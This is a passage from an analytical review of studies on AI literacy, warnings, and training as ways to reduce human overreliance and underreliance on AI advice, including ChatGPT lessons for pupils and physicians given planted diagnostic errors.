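The studies so far looked at people who already had an AI's answer. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, studied whether people want to use AI in the first place. In cross-country data and six further studies, they found that lower literacy usually goes with greater receptivity, although their four initial surveys showed that people did not expect this. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds*, literacy means objective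 knowledge of AI, and receptivity means interest in having AI complete tasks.

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense of magic. People who don't know how AI works are more likely to feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. According to the abstract on Longoni's university page, the pattern changes for tasks that people don't think need such qualities. This fits the explanation, since asking AI to sort a list of numbers, for example, should inspire less awe.

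Receptivity concerns the decision to hand a task to AI, before there is any output to accept, so this result doesn't show that less literate people accept more wrong output. Tully and colleagues also found that differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain the link between lower literacy and greater receptivity. If less literate people had wanted AI because they thought it made fewer mistakes, their receptivity would have been much closer to overreliance.

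Receptivity does affect how many errors a person meets:

wrong outputs accepted = tasks given to AI × share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs accepted

Suppose an AI is wrong on 10 percent of tasks. An enthusiast who gives it 100 tasks and accepts 30 percent of its errors ends up with 3 errors. A reluctant user who gives it 20 tasks and accepts 90 percent of its errors ends up with 1.8. The reluctant user is three times as overreliant but ends up with fewer errors because they use the AI less.

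A course that made AI seem less magical could therefore reduce the number of errors people accept simply by discouraging them from using it. Presenting AI as magical could have the opposite effect. According to the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), marketing that does this may encourage people to adopt AI but also to overestimate what it can do.

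### Results by outcome and measure

The literacy measures differ almost as much as the outcomes:

| Study | Literacy or familiarity measure | Outcome | Result for people who scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity | Choosing the recommended drug, right or wrong | Much less often |
| Pitts and colleagues | Self-rated literacy | Accepting right and rejecting wrong advice | No difference |
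| Leffrang and colleagues | Scale by Weber and colleagues | Using the AI's code | Less, especially when it was bad |
| Yazan and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity with AI items | Agreeing with wrong answers | No clear difference |
| Yazan and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity with AI items | Checking other sources | No clear difference |
| Yazan and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity with AI items | Being right when the chatbot was wrong | More often |
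| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rated literacy | Overestimating one's own score | More |
| Tully and colleagues | Tested literacy | Interest in having AI do tasks | Less |

The studies disagree on whether people who know more about AI take less of its advice. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning and programmers with higher AI literacy took less, while literacy made no clear difference among the Florida students or the people looking up facts. The timing of the advice might explain part of this. The programmers wrote their own code before they saw Copilot's, so they had their own answer to defend, while the students and the people looking up facts saw the AI's suggestion from the start. But the clinicians also saw the recommendation along with the case, so timing can't explain their behaviour. Their professional experience might, since most had been prescribing antidepressants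 for years. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving experts and novices the same advice, either from the start or after they had answered alone.

Studies also disagree about whether more literate people think well of AI. Florida students who rated their literacy more highly trusted the chatbot slightly more (.15), and clinicians who felt more familiar with machine learning found its advice more helpful. But Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more were less interested in using AI. Both findings could be correct, since self-rated and tested literacy are nearly unrelated. People who like AI may use it often and come to feel that they understand it, while people who actually understand it may find it less impressive. Yazan and colleagues' data fit the first half of this explanation, because frequent chatbot users rated their literacy more highly (.41) and trusted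 chatbots more (.33).

The results on judgement are the hardest to reconcile. Yazan and colleagues found that people with higher self-rated literacy were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, people who rated their technical understanding more highly were worse at sensing which of their own answers were wrong. The studies used different questionnaires and different tasks, one requiring people to look up facts and the other to reason. It's also possible to choose well but judge one's own choices poorly. Both studies asked people to rate their confidence in each answer. To test this explanation, Yazan and colleagues would also need to compare each person's confidence on right and wrong answers, as Fernandes and colleagues did, and see whether the more literate people were still worse at telling them apart.

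## Randomised tests of short lessons and warnings

Comparing users with more and less AI literacy can't isolate the effect of that literacy, because the users also differ in other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads a lesson or warning. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike in other respects, so a clear difference in how they treat AI advice probably comes from the lesson or warning.

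The results of these trials vary widely. One warning more than halved the share of wrong advice that people accepted, without making them reject more of the right advice. A lesson about ChatGPT seems mainly to have made pupils reject right answers, and a message urging distrust had almost no effect. The warning that worked best was tested on a task that people could do almost perfectly on their own.

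### Early results with simulated advisers

The first encouraging results came from simulated AI systems. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) gave people a short text warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. The warning significantly reduced overreliance, according to Puppart and Aru (2025) in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*.

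The text told people that errors occur and where they were likely. For example, if a system has learned from X-rays of adults, someone who understands where to expect errors can check its advice about children and still accept the rest.

In 2022 Chiang and Yin tested tutorials about machine learning. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists such tutorials among several measures that can reduce overreliance, but adds that the effects vary across tasks and users.

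In *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI*, Morrill and Noetel (2023) tested a five-minute text on university students. Puppart and Aru report that the text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which general suspicion of AI would not do.

Knowledge can also make people use AI more. Pinski and colleagues (2023) found that AI knowledge raised delegation to an AI that was helpful on average by 14.1 percentage points. If such an AI got 80 percent of tasks right and a person got 60 percent, delegating 14 more tasks in every 100 would produce about three more right answers, even if the person never checked the AI's work. Like receptivity, though, delegation comes before there is any answer to accept or reject.

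### A lesson about ChatGPT for Estonian pupils

Puppart and Aru tested whether a short lesson would also work with ChatGPT, which people may trust differently from a simulated system. In October 2024 they recruited final-year pupils, aged 18 or 19, from ten Estonian schools. All the pupils read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths.

The text for a randomly chosen group also explained how ChatGPT works (by predicting the next word), how to write a good prompt, and what kinds of mistakes ChatGPT makes. Screenshots showed real errors, including one in which ChatGPT had apparently described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. This group read for an average of 4.3 minutes, compared with 0.9 minutes for the control group.

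The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles written for 7th and 8th graders. Each puzzle had a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer and reasoning below it. The answers were right for four puzzles and wrong for four. In one wrong answer, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams. Pupils decided whether to use each answer, and those who declined chose from four other options.

| | With lesson | Without lesson |
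|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 19 | 17 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Discrimination | about 14 points | 25 points |
| Good decisions (of 8) | 4.6 | 5.0 |

A good decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The discrimination figures come from these subtractions:

with the lesson: 63.16 − 48.68 = 14.48 points

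without the lesson: 80.88 − 55.88 = 25.00 points

The pupils who took the lesson accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers, but this difference in overreliance was not statistically significant. They also rejected almost twice as many right answers, and this difference in underreliance was significant (p = .025).

Even when pupils rejected a wrong answer, they usually did not choose the right one. Across both groups, they rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the right option 22 times (32 percent). Picking at random from the four options would have been right 25 percent of the time.

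### How much a trial of 36 pupils can show

The paper's title states that the lesson does not reduce overreliance, but the trial was too small to establish that. The estimated reduction was 7 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from a reduction of about 27 points to an increase of about 13. The lesson could therefore reduce overreliance substantially or increase it.

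A 15-point reduction in overreliance would be a worthwhile result from four minutes of reading, but the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size, given how few pupils were in each group and how much they varied. For an 80 percent chance, the researchers would have needed about 60 pupils in each group. For the same chance of detecting a 7-point reduction, they would have needed about 250 in each.

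The increase in underreliance is better supported but also imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 33 points. The fall in discrimination is less certain than it appears in the table, because it combines the uncertainty in both error rates. If pupils' two error rates were unrelated, the estimated fall of 10.5 points would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way.

The researchers also dropped five pupils, about a fifth of the original lesson group, because they spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. The control group had no such lesson, so this rule removed careless readers only from the lesson group. If careless readers also tend to accept answers carelessly, leaving them out made the lesson look better at reducing overreliance than it was.

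Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains their results, because such an aversion should also have reduced overreliance. But overreliance did fall in their sample, and the interval includes a much larger fall. Averaged over right and wrong answers, acceptance fell from 68 to 56 percent, which is compatible with the lesson making pupils more suspicious of everything ChatGPT produced.

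### Why the lesson may have increased underreliance

One possible explanation is the content of the lesson, which warned pupils that ChatGPT can fail at even simple mathematical and logical reasoning. All eight tasks were mathematical or logical puzzles, so the warning applied equally to each of them. It was accurate, since half of the answers were wrong, but it gave pupils a reason to doubt every answer without helping them decide which ones to reject.

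The lesson's practical advice was also hard to use in the task. It suggested asking ChatGPT the same question several times, telling it to reason step by step, and checking facts in other sources. But the pupils were looking at a screenshot that already contained ChatGPT's reasoning, so they couldn't ask it anything. They could work through the puzzle themselves, but the lesson had not taught them to do that.

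There is no sign that pupils who had the lesson did more checking. Pupils in both groups took about 1.6 minutes on average to decide whether to use an answer, although they had no time limit. The lesson may have created doubt without leading to more checking.

Puppart and Aru also blame fast thinking for overreliance, because pupils who took longer over the wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −.41). However, pupils who took longer over the right answers also rejected more of them (.35), so slower pupils seem to have been more inclined to reject answers in general. Pupils may also have taken longer because they had already decided to reject ChatGPT's help and were solving the puzzle themselves.

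Whether such a lesson does more harm than good depends on how often the AI is wrong. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the lesson prevented 7.2 errors for every 100 wrong AI answers but led participants to lose 17.7 good answers for every 100 right ones. Because the trial used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the lesson would have been worthwhile there only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about 2.5 times as much harm as losing a right one.

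If ChatGPT had been right 90 percent of the time and pupils had reacted in the same way, the ratio of good answers lost to errors prevented would have been about 22. In every 100 answers, the lesson would have prevented 0.7 errors and lost pupils 16 good answers. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong therefore make general suspicion look much less harmful than it would be with a more accurate system.

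### A call for distrust

A warning can also simply tell people to be careful. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, ran four experiments with 131 people in total, who sorted abstract shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They worked alone in the first session, then saw the same kind of material in the second with advice that supposedly came from an AI.

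The researchers told everyone that the AI was generally good but could make some errors. They also told one randomly chosen group to remain cautious and to decide for themselves when to rely on it. They told this group that some AI errors are obvious to humans, and that human intuition can help detect those that aren't. The AI's advice was right about 90 percent of the time for most of the session, but its accuracy fell to 45 percent in the middle.

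People who received the call for distrust accepted 44.2 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 46.0 percent in the other group. They rejected 14.9 percent of the right advice, compared with 14.1 percent. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice was therefore 41 percentage points with the call and 40 without it.

These acceptance figures include advice that agreed with what the person already thought. The pattern is the same among only the cases where the advice contradicted the person's answer from the first session. People given the call for distrust switched to wrong advice 34.3 percent of the time and to right advice 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 34.8 and 74.1 percent for the others.

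Peters concludes, in a summary from the research centre TRR 318, that the instruction had "hardly any impact on the use of advice given by AI". According to the summary, calling for scepticism also tended to worsen performance. That claim rests on a small difference in how much the advice helped people, and one of the four experiments favoured the call for distrust. The safer conclusion is that the instruction made little difference.

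The study compares a strong warning with a mild one, because the control group also knew that the AI could make mistakes. It therefore doesn't show that warnings in general are useless. Emphasising a fact that people already know may do less than telling them for the first time.

### A standing disclaimer

Peters and Scharlau suggest that a warning might work better if it stays visible throughout the task. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer that appeared with every piece of advice. It reminded users to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, because the AI might not have their full context.

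The researchers recruited 400 people to answer two difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive ordinary advice, advice with a disclaimer, advice that highlighted words to which the model assigned low confidence, or advice that hinted at an answer without stating it.

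Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer. They combined both kinds of error in a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed / share of wrong advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. The ratio can rise merely because people become more suspicious. If a warning cuts the share of right advice followed from 80 to 50 percent and the share of wrong advice followed from 60 to 30 percent, the ratio rises from 1.3 to 1.7, but discrimination, the difference between the two shares, stays at 20 points.

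On the law school questions, the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and both overreliance and underreliance were lower than with ordinary advice. The other two formats also reduced overreliance on these questions, but people tended to follow less of the correct advice too.

The disclaimer brought no such gain on the jar task. When people saw the disclaimer, they moved their estimates less towards the AI's number, but they were no better at choosing when to move. One possible explanation is that people who doubt the AI can check its argument against the text of a reasoning question, but cannot check its estimate by counting the beans because some are hidden. The experiment did not test this explanation.

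The benefit on the reasoning questions is also uncertain because only about 100 of the 400 participants saw the disclaimer, and each answered just two such questions. Bo and colleagues tested the disclaimer and two other formats on two kinds of task, which gave them several chances to find a positive result. The disclaimer did not significantly change how many questions people finally got right. Bo and colleagues also warn that users may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

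### Warnings on an easy task

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports the clearest successes. In its three experiments, participants pretended to be doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common, so anyone could check the AI's recommendation by looking carefully at the picture.

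The simulated AI gave 60 recommendations, 10 of which were wrong. All 10 errors were on pictures with a 60–40 split between the colours. Before starting the first experiment, some people read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 percent were correct, and a third group received no information about its accuracy.

Participants who read that 20 percent of the recommendations were wrong accepted 13 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 20 percent among those who read that 80 percent were correct and 29 percent among those who read neither. All three groups rejected only about 1 or 2 percent of the right recommendations. Compared with saying nothing, stating the error rate raised the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations from about 70 to 85 percentage points.

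Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising errors rather than accuracy, but this trial does not firmly support that advice because the gap between 13 and 20 percent was not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that people who learned the error rate did better than those who did not.

People who received no accuracy information estimated that 22 percent of the AI's recommendations had been wrong, close to the true figure of 17 percent. Yet they had accepted more of the wrong advice than any other group. Since they formed this estimate after the task, they may have realised too late that the AI was unreliable. Or they may have noticed errors during the task but not treated them as a reason to check the advice.

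The second experiment replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations. People who read the warning accepted about 17 percent of the wrong advice, while people who didn't read it accepted about 30 percent. Again, the warning made no noticeable difference to how much correct advice people rejected.

In the third experiment, the same warning had no clear effect while the AI was giving advice. Warned people accepted 32 percent of the wrong recommendations, and unwarned people accepted 35 percent. The estimated difference is too imprecise to contradict the second experiment, because its rough confidence interval runs from a 15-point reduction to a 9-point increase. Across the two experiments combined, people accepted about 24 percent of the wrong recommendations with the warning and 32 percent without it, a smaller benefit than in the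 second experiment alone.

The third experiment also included people who did the task without any AI. They made errors on only 4 percent of the pictures that the AI got wrong, so even people who had read the warning did much worse on these pictures with the AI's help than they would have done alone. The warning prevented only a small share of the errors that came from seeing the AI's recommendations.

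### Health questions and risk messages

People often can't check what a chatbot tells them about a symptom, so it may be more useful to help them decide whether to ask at all. A 2025 trial, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested ways to do this. The researchers randomly assigned Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education to an animation, a set of images or a control group.

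Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT health questions, on a scale up to 5. For higher-risk questions, which would usually need a clinician's interpretation, the average rating was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. The materials did not change intentions to ask lower-risk questions. They also increased participants' knowledge of ChatGPT and reduced their trust in its answers.

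This effect is more selective than general suspicion, since people became warier only where the researchers wanted them to. But the trial measured intentions, and people who have just watched an animation about risky questions may simply know which response it recommends. They might still ask ChatGPT at home when no doctor is available.

The researchers also sorted the questions by risk rather than by whether ChatGPT would answer them correctly. Choosing not to ask ChatGPT a high-stakes question can be sensible even if the answer would probably be right, because one mistake could do serious harm. But that choice does not show that someone would recognise a mistake if they did ask.

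Zhou and colleagues compared detailed risk messages with the warning that many chatbots already carry. 116 American adults saw only the warning "AI can make mistakes" below sample health conversations. Another 384 first read cards describing risks, each with an example of a poor answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some of these people read about risks specific to health, and some also learned how language models produce errors.

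People who read the cards rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 among those who didn't, a moderate effect (d = −0.45, or a little under half a standard deviation). Describing health-specific risks lowered trust more than describing general ones, while explaining how the errors arise made no clear additional difference. The cards also reduced people's preference for a chatbot over a web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

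Lower trust did not make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In written comments, many people resolved to be careful and verify important information but rarely said what they would check or how.

The effect depended on participants' tested literacy, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two questions before the messages. Without the cards, people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident that they knew when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust mainly in this group. A rough calculation from the published results puts the fall in trust at about 0.7 points for someone who got both questions wrong and 0.1 for someone who got both right.

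Confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot rose only among people with high test scores. This finding was exploratory, but it (p = .001) would still be significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, while the corresponding result for trust (p = .033) would not. People may need some knowledge of AI before a list of risks helps them decide what to do.

More confidence is not necessarily an improvement, though. Participants never had to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment can't show whether the high scorers made better decisions or only felt more confident in them.

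### When a message improves discrimination

The trials that report both error rates differ mainly in what happened to the wrong advice:

| Trial | Message | Wrong advice accepted, with and without message | Right advice rejected, with and without message | Discrimination, with and without message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Lesson on ChatGPT | 49% and 56% | 37% and 19% | 14 and 25 points |
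| Peters and Scharlau | Call for distrust | 44% and 46% | 15% and 14% | 41 and 40 points |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% and 29% | About 1–2% in both groups | 85 and 70 points |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 2 | General warning | 17% and 30% | About 1–2% in both groups | 82 and 69 points |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 3 | General warning | 32% and 35% | About 1% in both groups | 67 and 64 points |

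The best results come from the task that people could already do. A warning gave them a reason to look at the tissue, and once they looked, they could see the error. The Estonian pupils had to solve a puzzle to know whether ChatGPT was right, and their low success rate after rejecting wrong answers suggests that many couldn't solve it. The people who sorted shapes and images for Peters and Scharlau fell in between. Their average performance when working alone corresponds to about 68 percent correct, if they favoured neither category.

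The law school questions don't fit this pattern neatly. People got only 36 percent of them right before seeing the advice, yet the disclaimer reduced both errors. Some people may be able to recognise a bad argument even when they can't find the answer themselves. The result could also be partly luck, because each person answered so few questions.

A short message is therefore most likely to help people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones when they have the skill and information to check but would otherwise not bother. When they can't check, or when the message casts doubt on every answer they are about to see, it is more likely to make them accept fewer answers, both correct and incorrect. It may have no effect if they already know that the AI makes mistakes.

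Telling people where an AI fails could help in more situations than a general warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to false AI output and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one reviewed study, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people find its errors on three kinds of task.

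In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people about the strengths and weaknesses of an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Before and after the lesson, participants decided whether they would use the model for each of the same 20 multiple-choice questions. Eighteen participants became better at predicting where it would fail. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. Most participants were language-technology researchers or their friends.

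An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same descriptions of the model's weaknesses and found no improvement in people's final answers. Stringham and colleagues point out that both results can be true. A person may correctly expect the model to fail on a question and still be unable to answer it. They may even use the model's answer because they have nothing better.

A lesson of this kind also needs errors that follow a pattern. Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching:

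coverage = errors on this type of question / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors on this type of question / right answers on this type of question

High coverage means that learning the pattern could prevent many errors, and a high error ratio means that avoiding the AI on those questions would lose few right answers. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five problem types with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model was wrong at least a third of the time. Together these types covered 37.6 percent of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2 percent.

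A user who perfectly learned GPT-4o's pattern would therefore still have no warning of almost nine-tenths of its errors on this set. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but as models improve, there may be fewer simple rules that a short lesson can teach.

People must also recognise which questions a rule covers. After the lesson by Stringham and colleagues, accuracy in predicting failures rose from 60 to 92 percent for elementary mathematics but fell from 64 to 12 percent for questions about moral scenarios. The researchers suggest that participants had matched those questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. Longer training, such as courses for physicians or the two-hour workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gives people time to practise judging when a rule applies, using actual AI answers.

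## Longer training and practice at finding errors

People can learn from a few minutes of reading that an AI makes mistakes, but they get little practice at catching them. A longer course gives them time to accept a wrong answer, learn that it was wrong and see which check would have exposed it. The best evidence on this kind of practice predates chatbots and comes from simulated control rooms. Most studies of longer courses on chatbots lack either an untrained comparison group or deliberately planted errors.

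### Operators who saw the aid fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked 24 engineering students to run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, then diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid at any time by clicking to display tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

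In the experiment, published in 2008, all the students first had four hours of training in finding and repairing faults by hand, so they had the skill to catch the aid's mistakes. The researchers also warned them all that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice with the aid, half the students saw it miss two faults out of ten, while the other half saw it handle all ten correctly. The experiment therefore compares a warning with the same warning plus seeing the aid fail.

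In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid dealt correctly with 11 faults, missed two and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

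The figures for the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. The samples are tiny, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance. It had almost vanished by the second missed fault, probably because the students who had received only a warning had now seen the aid fail. The other students had already learned during practice that it could fail.

But practice with missed alarms did not help anyone catch the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same group in which students who saw wrong diagnoses during practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but paid no more attention to the system when the aid gave no alarm.

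The students seem to have learned which part of the aid to doubt, and that is better than doubting all of it. But each kind of failure may need its own practice. If the same holds for chatbots, a lawyer who has practised spotting invented court cases might look up every citation and still accept a wrong summary of a real case. A chatbot can also fail in many more ways than the aid, which had only two functions to practise on.

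Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested in *Misuse of automation* whether people who have seen a diagnostic aid make one mistake are less likely to follow its next one. All 88 participants were engineering students who had passed a test of finding faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them always to cross-check the aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses until then.

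That is a large reduction, but it is based on only 11 errors. The earlier failure happened in the same session, at most about two hours before, so the result does not show how long the protection lasts.

More checking explains only part of the difference. Among the students who worked with the aid longest, those who had seen the early failure looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and the others looked at 92 percent. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had looked at every relevant reading, but four of those five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. An office worker could make the same mistake by opening the source of a chatbot's figure and only glancing at it. Practice therefore needs to cover comparing the evidence with the AI's answer, as well as the habit of opening the source.

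When students in the simulation ordered the wrong repair, the alarm also stayed red until they found the right one. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback. Nothing alerts them to an invented figure, so a course has to tell people which answers were wrong.

These experiments seem to conflict with the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey also co-wrote, that training cannot prevent automation bias. *Check the box!*, a paper on using AI to select job applicants, describes another exception, a flight simulation in which people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. The review's conclusion is easier to defend if "prevent" means "eliminate", because training reduced some errors in these experiments but some trained people still made them.

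### A two-hour workshop for French pupils

Among the studies of longer chatbot courses, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* comes closest to a fair comparison between trained and untrained people. In it, 116 pupils in their early teens at one French school each solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop, while the other 40 had not.

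The workshop explained how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. The class discussed common faults in chatbot answers, then split into small groups to practise. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. The exercises covered different subjects from the science problems in the test.

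Each problem in the test came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts contained the necessary details. The other three left out something important, so the chatbot was likely to give a generic or incomplete answer to them. The researchers did not tell the pupils that some prompts were incomplete.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted weak prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted good prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
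| Difference | 22.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score (of 20) | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The first two rows cover prompts for the chatbot, not its answers. A pupil who accepts a weak prompt has not yet accepted anything false, so these figures do not measure overreliance.

However, these results have the same problem as overreliance figures. Workshop pupils accepted fewer weak prompts but also slightly fewer good ones. They seem to have been better at telling the two apart, although the standard measure of this ability did not differ significantly between the groups (0.53 and 0.28, p = .15). The workshop may just have made pupils less willing to use any prompt they had not written.

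Rejecting a good prompt did the workshop pupils little harm, however. They scored slightly higher when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one, whereas pupils without the workshop scored about 4 points out of 20 lower. This suggests that the workshop pupils had learned to write a usable prompt.

The increase in follow-up questions is the clearest result. It suggests that the workshop helped pupils act on their doubts, which short warnings often seem to fail to do. But the pupils asked the same chatbot, which can fill gaps in an incomplete answer but may just repeat a false claim. The workshop did not aim to teach pupils to check facts against other sources.

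Pupils also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Those who had attended the workshop distinguished more sharply between answers to good prompts and answers to weak ones (p = .012). This result comes closest to discrimination as defined earlier. But a pupil could do well by doubting any answer to a vague question, which would not help them spot a false answer to a clear one.

The difference in final scores is small and uncertain. It was just significant in the researchers' test, which compares the pupils' ranks (p = .04), but a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in averages, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about −0.2 to 2.4 points.

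Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable. Pupils in a class share teachers and influence one another, so 20 classmates provide less information than 20 unrelated pupils. Suppose that each class supplied 20 pupils and that a tenth of the variation in scores lay between classes. Then:

effective number of pupils = 116 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 40

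The two groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI before the study, but the researchers had no measure of either group's ability in science.

Absences could also have made the workshop look more effective than it was. Twenty-seven pupils, roughly a quarter of those who attended the workshop, missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. Workshop pupils had to be present on two days to be included in the results, while control pupils had to be present on only one. If pupils with better attendance are also more diligent, the workshop group would have done better even without the workshop.

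The control pupils had no alternative activity. Workshop pupils had spent part of two hours using a chatbot, so some of their advantage may have come from recent practice with the tool and not from learning how it fails. Giving the control group the same time with a chatbot, but no teaching, would have separated the effect of practice from that of teaching. The test came only two days later, so the study can't show whether the pupils would still have asked follow-up questions after a month.

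Pupils' ratings of their familiarity with AI and their attitudes to it did not correlate with their scores (r = .01), and the workshop barely changed those ratings, so questionnaires would not have detected most of what changed.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

Physicians in Pakistan received ten times as much training as the French pupils. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions and conventional medical resources.

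The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive unaltered ChatGPT suggestions and the other half to receive suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's public registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should be able to identify them.

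| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the other three would have been about 28 points on the main score. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss would be larger among those who did.

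#### Misled, or merely without help?

Under the plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points towards the main score for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each, choosing the best one and proposing next steps. This score does not show how often doctors accepted wrong suggestions, because a doctor could lose points by copying an error or by rejecting it and then failing to work out the right answer.

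An earlier trial suggests how much a lack of good advice could lower diagnostic reasoning scores. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan completed up to six cases, either with a language model or with conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 71.4 percent and those without it scored 42.6 percent. The difference was 27.5 points after adjustment.

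If the doctors in the later trial benefited from ChatGPT to the same extent, losing good advice on half of the cases would have cost them:

27.5 × 3/6 ≈ 14 points

That is almost exactly the loss the researchers measured, so doctors might have scored just as badly on the altered cases if ChatGPT had given no suggestion. The comparison is rough because the trials involved different doctors and perhaps different cases, but it shows why the later trial needed a group working without AI. The researchers attribute the whole gap to automation bias, but some of it may reflect how much good advice helps.

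The earlier trial also points to the opposite error, making too little use of good AI output. The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who could consult it, so the doctors must have rejected some good suggestions, failed to ask for them or not used them fully.

#### What a trial of trained doctors can't show

All 44 physicians had taken the course. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not enable them to make up for ChatGPT's errors, but it can't show whether the training helped, because there were no untrained doctors to compare them with. The effect of training would be:

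benefit of training = points untrained doctors lose to the errors − points trained doctors lose

The trial measured only the loss among trained doctors, which was 14 points. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points, the course halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost 8, it increased the loss.

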